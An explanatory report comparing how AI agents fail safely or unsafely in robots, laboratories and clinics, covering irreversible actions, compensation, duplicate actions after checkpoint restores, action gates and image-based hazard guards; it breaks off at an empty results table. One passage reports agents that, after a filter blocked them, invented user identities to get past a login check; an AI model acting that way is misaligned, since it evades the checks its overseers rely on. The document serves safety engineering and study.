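# AI agents in robots, laboratories and clinics: their safety problems compared

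## How agents work in robots, laboratories and clinics

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to its input, and by itself it can only produce text. In an agent, the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. The same loop that lets a model search the web or edit a file can also let it steer a robot arm, start an instrument in a chemistry laboratory or enter an order in a hospital's records.

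Once a model can execute actions, its hallucinations (fluent but unfounded statements) can become concrete failures, as Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) point out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Someone who reads a wrong dose in a chat window can still ignore it, but an agent that places orders may already have sent one for that dose to the pharmacy.

### The agent loop

A run begins with a goal, which a person usually supplies in ordinary language. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes out what follows as a cycle. The agent takes an observation $o_t$ of its environment $E_t$: a camera image, a measurement, a page of a record. It retrieves whatever seems relevant, $m_t$, from its memory $M_t$. The model $\pi$ proposes an action $p_t$, and separate checks $V$ validate the proposal. One of the available tools $T$ then executes the validated action $a_t$, which changes both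 the environment and the memory. In symbols:

$$o_t \leftarrow \mathrm{Obs}(E_t), \qquad m_t \leftarrow \mathrm{Retrieve}(M_t, o_t)$$

$$p_t \sim \pi(o_t, m_t)$$

$$a_t \leftarrow \mathrm{Validate}(V, p_t)$$

$$E_{t+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{Exec}(E_t, T, a_t), \qquad M_{t+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{Update}(M_t, o_t, a_t, E_{t+1})$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its proposal from a probability distribution, so the same observation and memory may lead to a different proposal on another run. The last line combines the memory and the environment. Software can restore the memory to an earlier version if it has kept a copy, but it has no copy of the environment with which to undo damage such as a broken glass.

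Arunkumar and colleagues describe the same cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made without seeing the full state of the world. A robot's camera may miss a glass behind a bowl, and a patient's record may not yet show the tablet a nurse gave five minutes ago. An agent can therefore reason correctly and still choose a harmful action if it could not observe a fact relevant to the decision.

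The model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and gives its details, such as a patient number, a drug and a dose. Because the message has fixed fields, a program can inspect it before anything happens. A format check catches a missing dose or a word where a number belongs, but not a plausible dose for the wrong patient. To catch that kind of error, designers need an action gate. This is a check outside the model, such as a rule or a person's approval, that a proposed action must pass before software carries it out. Xu proposes matching the amount of checking to the action. Under this proposal, queries that only read data can go ahead with little deliberation, while writes and other operations that are hard to undo require further evidence or human confirmation.

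An agent's memory includes the text the model can read during a run and the notes and database entries saved between runs. These saved records matter most in long projects. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated laboratories, recommends that agents carry context, decisions and lessons through a long campaign of experiments instead of rebuilding them in each prompt. The drawback is that errors in memory also carry over to later runs.

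### A table, a reaction and a potassium level

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear the table. The observation is a camera image showing two plates, a half-full glass and a newspaper. The model outputs an action, moving the glass to the sink, and a controller moves the arm to carry it out. The next image shows the result, such as the glass in the sink or a spill on the floor. The cycle then repeats with the plates.

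Turning "move the glass" into the motion of many joints is a separate problem, and developers have approached it in different ways. In *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications*, Raptis, Kapoutsis and Kosmatopoulos (2025) reviewed 30 papers on systems tested on physical robots. They describe a common pattern in which the language model breaks the task into steps and conventional robot software controls the movement. In Google's PaLM-SayCan, for example, a separate model estimates which steps the robot can physically carry out at that moment.

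A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *π0.5* describes one such model, trained on a mixture of images, language commands, subtask predictions and low-level robot actions. Figure's *Helix* has a slow part that interprets the scene and the goal, and a fast part that produces movements at 200 Hz, or one command every five milliseconds. A person cannot approve each command at that speed, so any check on the movement itself has to be done by a runtime monitor, which is software that watches an action while it is under way and can stop it.

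In a laboratory, an agent might be asked to find which oxidant gives the best yield of a dye. It reads the results so far, proposes the next oxidant and the conditions, and sends the job to a liquid-handling robot. An instrument measures how much dye has formed, and the agent uses the result to plan the next experiment. A laboratory built around this cycle is called a self-driving laboratory.

Such a laboratory doesn't need a language model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a platform that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and an algorithm varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time.

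Language models let software take over more of the work. AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has several cooperating agents that handle everything from the literature search and choice of reagents to the instrument code and analysis of results, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. Its builders present each instrument to the model as a callable service, with a plain-language description of what it can do, so the model can start a machine the same way it calls any other tool.

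An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of a patient. Programs read and write these records through FHIR, a standard format and interface that the major commercial vendors support, according to *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on physicians' tasks. A program sends a GET request to read laboratory results or notes, which doesn't change the patient's care. It sends a POST request to create something new, such as a medication order or a referral, which can lead a pharmacist and a nurse to act.

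*MedAgentBench* (2025), another test of clinical agents, includes a task in which the agent checks a patient's most recent potassium level and orders potassium if it is low. The dose is 10 milliequivalents by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L below the threshold, so with a threshold of 3.5 mmol/L, a result of 3.2 mmol/L leads to an order for 30 milliequivalents. The record system then confirms that the order exists.

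That confirmation applies only to the record. The patient's blood potassium has not changed yet, and only a later blood test can show whether the order helped. The calculation also does not account for whether the 3.2 reading is from this morning or last week, or whether a doctor has already prescribed the replacement.

### Five points of comparison

All three examples run the same loop, but its surroundings differ in ways that decide how much a given safeguard is worth.

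| | Robot | Laboratory | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent acts on | Objects, in a space that people share | Samples, reagents and instruments | The record, and through it the staff and the patient |
| Whether the action can be undone | Sometimes: the robot can put a plate back but cannot mend it | Rarely for the sample itself; fresh material allows another attempt | Often until someone acts on the order; not after the patient takes the drug |
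| How soon an error shows | Often within seconds | From minutes to the day another team repeats the work | From hours to months, and sometimes never |
| Which source is authoritative | The scene itself, through current sensor readings | Raw instrument data, tied to the right sample | The official record, which may lag behind the patient |
| Who is answerable | Maker, operator or owner, depending on the arrangement | The scientists who set the goal and the limits | The clinician who approves the order, and the hospital |

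Few entries in the row on undoing are a plain yes or no. A laboratory cannot recover a spoiled sample, but it can run the reaction again if it has stock left. Repeating the step does not help a patient who has swallowed the wrong tablet. Sometimes a second action can offset the first without erasing it, which engineers call compensation.

Delay in noticing an error matters because the loop keeps running. PoLARIS averages one experiment every six minutes. If a pump in such a laboratory delivered slightly too little liquid and this went unnoticed overnight, about 120 results would carry the error. The algorithm would also have chosen the later recipes based on the earlier, faulty measurements. By contrast, a dropped glass is normally visible in the next camera image. A false drug allergy entry in a health record may have no effect until a doctor needs to prescribe that drug years later.

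When two sources disagree, someone has to know which one to trust. For a robot, a clear view of the table takes precedence over memory, so if the memory contains a glass that the view doesn't show, the memory is out of date. In the laboratory, the instrument's raw data take precedence over an agent's account of them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) could therefore test an agent's ranking of oxidants against a scripted calculation from the instrument's signals, and the two rankings matched. The problem is harder in the clinic, because the official source is the record, which can disagree with the patient, and an agent that works through FHIR has access only to the record.

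The row on answerability is the least settled of the five. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and argue that it is impossible unless people can reconstruct the agent's behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Even good evidence may implicate several people. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) observes that human expertise supports AutoDNA even when the person requesting an experiment does not supply it. The scientist who set the goal may then be unable to judge the protocol, while the engineers who could judge it may never have seen the request. A home robot with a remote operator raises a similar problem.

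### What is in use at the end of 2026

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), one of the early warnings about scientific agents, urged developers to put safeguards ahead of more powerful capabilities. The dangers it listed included an agent picking the wrong tool and setting off a hazardous reaction.

Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That count covers industrial robots of every sort and doesn't show how many run on the newer AI models. Robots that run on those models are mostly on trial. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot from the company Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot, with additional safety barriers in place.

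Homes are more difficult. Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.5 model can clean kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered, though not always at the first attempt. The company Figure reports that its robots finished 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. 1X is taking pre-orders for a home robot with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human supervisor for tasks the robot can't do alone.

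Larger deployments are still only planned. The logistics company GXO aims to use up to 1,000 warehouse humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). General language models are also starting to control robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes OpenAI's Astra controlling a robotic arm from video, although OpenAI did not design it for physical work. The same article cautions that doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

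Laboratories have gone further with real hardware, usually for a narrow range of experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated experiments run around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, one AI-driven system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark.

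Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced AutoDNA in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), and it appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. Its longest demonstration took 11,382 hardware operations to write digital data into DNA and read them back correctly. Turner notes that people still prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, and that the demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, with no cells or animals.

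In the oxidant study, Aspuru-Guzik's agent submitted measurements to a real instrument within limits that people had set. When it chose which samples to measure under varying limits, it worked in a simulation that replayed stored data.

Clinical products mostly read, summarise and document. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes one such tool at Sentara Health, a system of 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina. Case managers use it inside the electronic health record to summarise a patient's history and to get answers to questions about that history. Each citation in an answer opens the original chart entry, so the user can check the answer against it.

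Oracle's agent for nurses goes further and writes to the record. It offers bedside charting as well as voice search and summaries, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*. The article covers the product's launch and gives no evidence of how accurate the charting is. Epic, another large record vendor, is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). The potassium order belongs to an earlier stage of development. In *MedAgentBench* the agent works in a virtual record, and *PhysicianBench* gives each task its own isolated server, so a wrong order in either test reaches no patient.

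## Actions that cannot be undone

How much harm an agent's mistake does depends largely on what people can do about it afterwards. Some actions are reversible, meaning that a later action can restore the earlier state, at least in every respect that matters. Others allow only compensation, in which a second action offsets the effect. With still others, people can only keep the harm from spreading and treat the damage already done.

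| | Robot | Laboratory | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | It puts a closed box on the wrong shelf, then moves it back | The agent sets the wrong temperature for a run that has not started, then corrects it | The agent saves a wrong draft order that nobody has acted on, then deletes it |
| Compensable | It drills a hole in the wrong place, then fills it | The agent adds too much acid, then neutralises it with a base, which leaves more liquid and some salt | The agent sends a wrong order to the pharmacy, then cancels it; the pharmacist may already have prepared the dose |
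| Effects can only be limited | It breaks a glass; someone clears the pieces before anyone steps on them | The agent overheats the only sample of a protein; staff stop the run and discard the results | The patient swallows the wrong tablet; staff watch for side effects and treat them |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, makes a similar distinction. A shop can sometimes refund a purchase an agent made online, but when a robot knocks over a glass, nobody can undo it.

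The clinic column could describe a single drug order as it progresses. The order is a draft at nine, it is with the pharmacy at ten, and the patient has taken the drug by noon. If a developer marks the "place order" tool as reversible, that label is correct for only about an hour.

Software can keep an action reversible for longer by holding an outgoing order or message in a staging buffer and checking it before releasing it. A robot arm already swinging towards a glass can't be held back this way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites work in which such a buffer reduced irreversible mistakes. The check causes a delay, which is acceptable for a routine referral but may not be for an emergency order.

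### Compensating for a half-finished task

Many tasks fail partway through, as when an agent books a flight and then finds that the hotel is full. The flight and the hotel belong to different companies, so the agent cannot book both in a single operation that succeeds or fails as a whole. Database researchers addressed this problem with the saga, a sequence of steps in which each step has a compensating step prepared in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models.

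Write $T_i$ for the $i$-th step and $C_i$ for the step that compensates for it. If step $T_j$ fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; \dots,\; T_{j-1},\; T_j \text{ (fails)},\; C_{j-1},\; \dots,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

A saga undoes steps in reverse order because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Chang and Geng's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, which takes five bookings: the outward flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the basic saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outward flight. That may cancel more than necessary, so SagaLLM also stores a graph of which booking depends on which, and under what condition. The software uses the graph to find the bookings that the failure affects, and the agent replans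 only that part of the trip.

The traveller pays a fee to cancel the flight, so she doesn't end up exactly where she started. This counts as compensation in the table, even when engineers call it "rollback".

A system can compensate for an earlier action only if the necessary details have been kept. For each step, SagaLLM records the inputs and outputs, the time, whether the step finished, the compensating action and whatever that action requires, such as a booking number or a cancellation deadline. It keeps these records outside the model's context because models can lose track of facts during a long task. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to plan a Thanksgiving dinner so that someone was home while the turkey was in the oven. After a flight delay, the model wrote a new schedule that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for a 60-minute drive, although the prompt had stated both the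 drive time and the need for someone to stay home.

The tests date from March 2025 and used planning problems of this sort, in which "cancelling" a step means editing a timetable. They are relevant to whether an agent can keep a plan consistent, though newer models may no longer make those particular mistakes. They don't show how often a compensation succeeds with a real airline, and they are even less relevant to robots or pharmacies.

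Sagas also lack isolation, the property of ordinary database transactions that hides intermediate states from other users. Each step in a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on it before the compensating step runs. This hardly matters for a hotel room, but in a hospital a nurse may give the drug before the order is cancelled.

Some steps have no compensating action that can undo them. Suppose a laboratory agent reserves an instrument, thaws the last vial of an enzyme, mixes the reaction and then finds that the instrument is broken. It can release the reservation, but refreezing the vial may not restore the enzyme's activity. Ding and colleagues point out that transactional designs assume that a compensating action exists and that someone can reconstruct the original state, which is not true of irreversible outside effects. A designer can still reduce the damage by reordering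 the steps. If the agent tests the instrument before thawing the vial, the most likely failure happens while everything is still reversible.

### Sending the same request twice

A saga also works only if the software can determine which steps have succeeded, and over a network it can't always do so. Suppose the agent sends an order for 30 milliequivalents of potassium and receives no confirmation. The agent can't tell whether the order never arrived or whether it arrived and the confirmation was lost. Sending the order again could give the patient a double dose, but not sending it could leave the patient with none.

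An idempotency key, a label attached to the request, resolves this:

1. Before sending the order, the program creates a key, say "potassium-581", and attaches it.
2. The record system places the order and stores the key together with its reply.
3. If no reply arrives, the program sends the order again with the same key.
4. The record system finds the key in its list, places no second order, and returns the stored reply.

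The receiving system has to support this, and plenty of laboratory and robot hardware may not. Sometimes a designer can get the same protection by wording the command differently. If "move the gripper ten centimetres to the left" is sent twice, the gripper moves twenty centimetres, but "move the gripper to this position" leaves it in the same place however often it is sent. Likewise, repeating "dispense 5 ml" gives 10 ml, but repeating "fill to 5 ml" still gives 5 ml if the machine can measure the level.

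None of this helps if the request itself is wrong. An idempotency key guarantees at most one wrong order.

### Why a restored agent can act twice

The scheme works only if the second request carries the same key as the first. Agents built on language models can break the scheme in a way ordinary programs seldom do.

Many agent frameworks save the agent's state at intervals, creating checkpoints from which it can resume after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can cause an agent to make the same payment twice. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, makes the transfer, and then calls a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, which has no record of the payment, so the agent writes the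 request again with a different reference number. The bank has no earlier transfer under that number, so it pays out another $500, and both payments look legitimate in its records.

The usual protections against repeating an action rely on the retry being identical to the original request. But a language model writes the request again each time, and rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

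Zheng and colleagues tested this with the Claude Code agent software running the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank. Duplicates occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. They had placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible step, so the result shows that a restore can cause duplicates but gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary use. They also collected user reports of repeated or leftover effects from 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and cards charged twice. Not all of these came from restoring a checkpoint. For example, in one framework a tool ran again after the user had approved it.

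Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval that has already been used. In another scenario, an employee obtains a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent holds the approval again and has no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. A service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted the reuse in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

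Even a list of used approvals may not prevent a repeated action. According to Shah and Kathrotia, an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can receive a new single-use token for an approval it has already acted on. The system that issues the tokens therefore has to count how often each approval has led to an action, and store that count outside the agent's prompt so that restoring the agent does not reset it.

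ACRFence is a proposed layer between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number differ, the layer returns the old reply and executes nothing. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not built the layer when they published, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deliberately tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since introduced REMIT, a tool that uses the same kinds of remedies. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists several other recovery systems for agents, but notes that earlier work had not comprehensively analysed the security of checkpoints and rollback.

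Restoring an earlier state can be incomplete inside the computer too. The server that runs a model saves time by storing intermediate calculations from earlier text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Clearing and rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

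Checking whether an action has already happened is harder in physical work than in banking, because a bank records its transactions. If a laboratory agent restarts after dispensing 5 ml into a well, the well has no reference number to show that the step was done. The agent has to check the instrument's log or weigh the plate before it dispenses more.

### Rechecking at the moment of execution

Checking the current state before acting is useful even when nothing has crashed, because the situation can change between an approval and the action. For example, a physician might approve potassium at 8:10 on the basis of a result of 3.2 mmol/L, and the order might wait in a queue until 8:40. If a new result of 3.7 arrives in the meantime, or a colleague prescribes potassium separately, the order is wrong by 8:40 even though the approval was sound when given.

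To catch this, the software has to store the information the approval was based on: the patient, the dose, the particular test result and the list of active orders. Just before sending the order, it reads these items again. If any of them has changed, it returns the order to the physician with the difference marked.

Permission can also lapse. In an evaluation protocol for agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues give each permission a number, the "permission epoch", which goes up whenever someone's authority changes. If the physician approves an order under epoch 4 and then hands the patient over to another team, the number rises to 5. At execution, the software compares the order's epoch with the current one and stops because they differ. A memory system that Ding and colleagues ran in their small pilot stored no such number, so later software could not make this comparison.

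Conditions can change in the short gap between the last check and the action. A database can prevent this by making the check and the write one indivisible operation. This is impossible in a kitchen, where a child may reach for a glass after the camera's last image, so a robot also needs a runtime monitor. Laboratory runs can last for hours, so a check at the start cannot guarantee conditions at the end.

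### What happens after a refusal

When an action fails a check, it is blocked but the task remains unfinished, so the agent usually tries something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce limits on agents. In one study, which used simulated customer-service tasks, a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they tried other ways to complete the task, and some invented user identities to get past a login check.

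Another system in the review, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted alternative while it is still writing the tool call. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two systems were tested in separate studies, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a gate should offer the agent a permitted alternative, such as a safe substitute or asking a person.

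The timing of a check also limits what it can catch. Checking a plan before the first action requires the whole plan, which an agent that chooses one action at a time doesn't have. A check at each step works for such an agent, but it doesn't account for later steps, so it may let the agent thaw the last vial for an experiment that the check then blocks. Analysis after the run is useful for audits but comes too late to prevent anything.

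A gate also needs correct rules, and Dantas and colleagues regard this as the main bottleneck. In one test of translating plain-language planning problems into a formal planning language, 96.1% of the translations by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. A hospital that used a model to translate its medication policy could end up with rules that run without error but check the wrong thing.

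Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, and the customer-service finding comes from a single study. One person did the original screening for their review, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten earlier studies that met the criteria but were missing from the review's 38.

### When to ask a person first

Asking a person about every action would be slow, and it would defeat much of the purpose of an agent. A comparison of expected costs gives a rough rule for when to ask. Let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, and $L$ the loss if it is wrong and nobody repairs anything. Let $r$ be the share of that loss that people can recover afterwards. Without a review, the expected loss that nobody can recover is $p \times L \times (1-r)$. A reviewer who catches a share $d$ of the errors prevents that share of the loss, and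 asking costs $c$, including the delay. So the agent should ask if

$$p \times L \times (1-r) \times d > c$$

As an invented example, suppose the chance of error is 2% ($p = 0.02$), the loss is 10,000, a reviewer catches 80% of errors ($d = 0.8$) and each question costs 20. If people can recover 90% of the loss ($r = 0.9$), the left side is $0.02 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 16$, which is less than 20, so the agent goes ahead. If they can recover nothing ($r = 0$), the left side is 160 and the agent asks. The agent switches between asking and going ahead at $r = 0.875$.

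The answer for the irreversible case is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. In the recoverable case, raising $p$ from 2% to just over 2.5% reverses the decision. In the irreversible case, the agent should still ask even if $p$ is nearly eight times smaller, or if the reviewer catches only a little more than one error in ten. That margin is reassuring because reviewers miss errors, especially when requests pile up. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for clearly irreversible actions, and the borderline cases mostly involve damage that someone can repair.

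Organisations will also disagree about the inputs. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing limits on agents. It lets users write their own rules because a payment without human review may be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

A more serious problem with the rule is that nobody knows $p$ for a new task. An agent with no errors in 300 independent test runs could still have an error rate of about 1%, the usual 95% upper limit. At that rate, the formula gives 80 in the irreversible example, so the agent should still ask. It would take about 1,200 error-free runs to lower the limit to 0.25%, where asking stops being worthwhile, and this assumes that real kitchens and patients resemble the test cases. The rule also treats each action separately, but an agent that misreads a unit will repeat the error on every order until someone notices.

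The other failure concerns $L$. A broken glass is easy to price, but there is no agreed price for a lasting injury, and an average can hide a small chance of a death among many harmless outcomes. The formula also doesn't account for the hospital saving the reviewer's time while the patient bears the risk. For actions that could seriously hurt someone, it makes more sense to replace the calculation with a fixed requirement, such as a clinician's signature on the order or a scientist's approval before a hazardous reaction starts. The formula is better suited to property, materials and machine time.

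### How much research deals with recovery

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the operations and properties each addresses. Only 27 offered any way to roll back, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 72 with authority, meaning what permits a stored piece of information to influence an action.

These figures depend on how the works were collected. Ding and colleagues began with 97 works, drawn from recent surveys and closely related papers, and followed citations in both directions. They then searched four scholarly sources in 15 rounds, mainly for work from 2023 to June 2026. In eight of those rounds, they searched for rollback, authority, deletion and similar topics, which added 171 works. The collection should therefore, if anything, overrepresent work on recovery.

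The count is not a census, though, and 27 out of 435 is not a failure rate, because the 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and some older papers on human memory, which had no reason to offer a rollback. Most are research papers, so the count doesn't show how many products on the market can undo an action. The rollback label is also uncertain. A second person independently coded 236 of the works, and the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. Even if the count were off by several works in either direction, rollback would still be far less common than retrieval.

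The figure of 27 also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues expect the last to be rarer than the total suggests, and it is the one a robot, laboratory or clinic would most need. None of the 435 works reports how often agents recovered after their stored information was corrupted, or what resources that took.

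## Stopping a robot before it does harm

A robot cannot undo a burn or a broken glass, so most of its safeguards have to work before or during the movement. This is hard because dangerous actions often begin with an ordinary request. For example, watering a plant is dangerous if there is a power strip under the pot, and heating soup in a microwave is dangerous if the bowl is metal.

### Four chances to catch a dangerous action

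Software can check a robot's instructions, its plan, the scene around it or its movement. Later checks can use more information about the danger but leave less time to act.

| | Information available | A danger it can catch | What it misses | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The words of the request | "Smash the window" | Anything that depends on the room | Seconds, before planning starts |
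| Plan | The steps and their order | The robot leaves the kitchen with the hob still on | Objects that the plan doesn't mention | Seconds or longer, if the whole plan exists in advance |
| Scene | A current image and the next action | A metal bowl going into the microwave | Anything outside the camera's view, and later changes | Until the arm starts to move |
| Movement | Live video and sensor readings | A cup tipping over a laptop | Slow harm, such as contaminated food | Often a fraction of a second |

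Checking the instruction mainly helps against deliberate misuse, which is often clear from the wording alone. Checking the plan can also add a missing step, such as having the robot move a power strip before it waters a plant.

Whether a robot's action causes an ordinary household accident depends mostly on the scene. Designers can write rules against known dangers in AgentSpec, a language for setting limits on agents. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing a rule for every known danger is impractical in a crowded room, because there are too many combinations of actions and objects to list. Recent guards therefore use a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text.

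### Judging an action from a photograph

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained a small model of this kind to work alongside the robot's planner. EMBGuard receives an image $I$ and a proposed action $a$, and gives three answers:

$$(I, a) \rightarrow (r_{\text{bin}},\; r_{\text{type}},\; h)$$

The first answer, $r_{\text{bin}}$, is whether the action is risky. The second, $r_{\text{type}}$, is one of seven kinds of risk, such as fire, electric shock or crushing. The third, $h$, describes the hazard in words.

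The training examples come in variants, so the model must consider the action as well as the objects. In one, the robot waters a plant above a power strip, which is risky. In another, the robot moves the strip away, which is safe. A third has no strip, so watering is safe. Some scenes contain two hazards, such as the strip and an unstable table, each triggered by a different action. An image generator turned the written scenes into pictures, which gave 15,100 pairs of image and action, about half of them risky.

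For the main test, the team photographed 329 real scenes in homes, laboratories and other places. The larger EMBGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, judged 54.3% of them correctly, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested. Random guessing would score about 50%, since the set is roughly balanced between risky and safe scenes. People judged 85.6% of a sample correctly, so the photographs usually contained enough information. EMBGuard scored higher, at 71.2%, on generated images like those in its training data.

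Large general models tended to give too many false warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83.3% of the safe scenes as risky. In a second test, on simulated household tasks, it caught about 88% of the risky steps, but nearly four in five of its warnings were false.

The description of the hazard matters because the planner uses it to decide what to do instead. When Choi and colleagues gave planners the correct risk type and hazard, the planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong. On the real photographs, however, EMBGuard named the correct hazard in only 14.6% of the risky scenes it had correctly flagged. It might therefore be right to stop the robot but then cause it to respond to the wrong hazard.

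EMBGuard takes about 0.7 seconds per check on one graphics card, which is fast enough to use before each step of a plan. It works only on actions described in words, so it can't check the output of a vision-language-action model, which produces movements directly.

HomeGuard works more slowly. It first draws a box around the object the robot will handle, such as the microwave, then draws boxes around anything nearby that could make the action dangerous, and only then assesses the risk. Lu and colleagues trained it on edited photographs of real rooms, in which the same instruction appears with a metal bowl in one image and a ceramic bowl in another. They rewarded the model for the right verdict and also for boxes that closely matched the correct ones.

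In a test on 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 91.0% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the safe ones. The model it was trained from flagged 67.6% of the unsafe scenes and 32.6% of the safe ones. The boxes seem to help mainly by reducing false alarms. When Lu and colleagues trained the smaller version without the reward for accurate boxes, it still flagged 91.0% of the unsafe scenes, but its false alarm rate rose from 22.0% to 42.4%.

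HomeGuard's results look far better than EMBGuard's, but they come from different tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested on both, was right on 56.8% of EMBGuard's photographs, while its results on HomeGuard's scenes work out to about 77% correct. The prompts differed too, but much of the gap between the two guards probably comes from EMBGuard's scenes being harder.

HomeGuard was also less accurate on images from outside its own test. On images from SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and hazardous household tasks in a simulator, it caught 80.8% of the dangers and wrongly flagged 30.7% of the safe scenes, more than twice its false-alarm rate on its own test.

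### What false alarms cost

A guard that stops every action would never miss a danger, but it would make the robot useless. Even a moderate rate of false alarms would interrupt the robot often, because most actions in a home are safe.

Suppose a robot takes 200 actions a day and two of them are dangerous. At the rates from HomeGuard's own test, the guard would catch the dangerous actions nine times out of ten. It would also needlessly stop the robot about 26 times a day ($198 \times 0.131$). At the SafeAgentBench rate, that would rise to about 61. People who have to clear dozens of false alarms a day will start to approve actions without looking, or turn the guard off.

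These numbers may be too pessimistic. The safe scenes in HomeGuard's test closely resemble dangerous ones, whereas a robot carrying a cushion across an empty floor should be easier to judge. Without recordings of everyday life in ordinary homes, nobody can tell how much lower the rate would be there.

HomeGuard also takes about ten seconds per check, so 200 checks would add more than half an hour of waiting. A designer could use it only for irreversible actions and use EMBGuard or simple rules for the rest.

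A good warning can also help the robot finish its task. When Lu and colleagues gave HomeGuard's warnings to a planner in a simulator, the share of tasks it completed rose from 61.4% to 73.9%, and the share it completed safely rose from 29.5% to 45.7%. In one example, the robot has to pour a drink near an open laptop, and the warning leads it to move the laptop first. Even with the warnings, more than half of the tasks failed or involved something unsafe.

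### Watching the movement

A scene can become unsafe after a robot's arm starts moving. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can notice an accident developing in a video. Each of its 438 clips comes from a physics simulator or a video generator and shows a robot doing something dangerous. (Lu and colleagues use the same name for a separate test with still images.)

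Annotators marked four moments in each clip:

1. The danger first becomes visible, for example when the arm starts to swing towards a vase.
2. The deadline for a warning passes, 200 milliseconds before the next moment.
3. The accident becomes unavoidable.
4. The impact happens.

A useful warning falls between the first and second moments. The results for five of the systems, as percentages of all clips, show how rarely that happened:

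| System | Too early | In time | Late, but before impact | No warning before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
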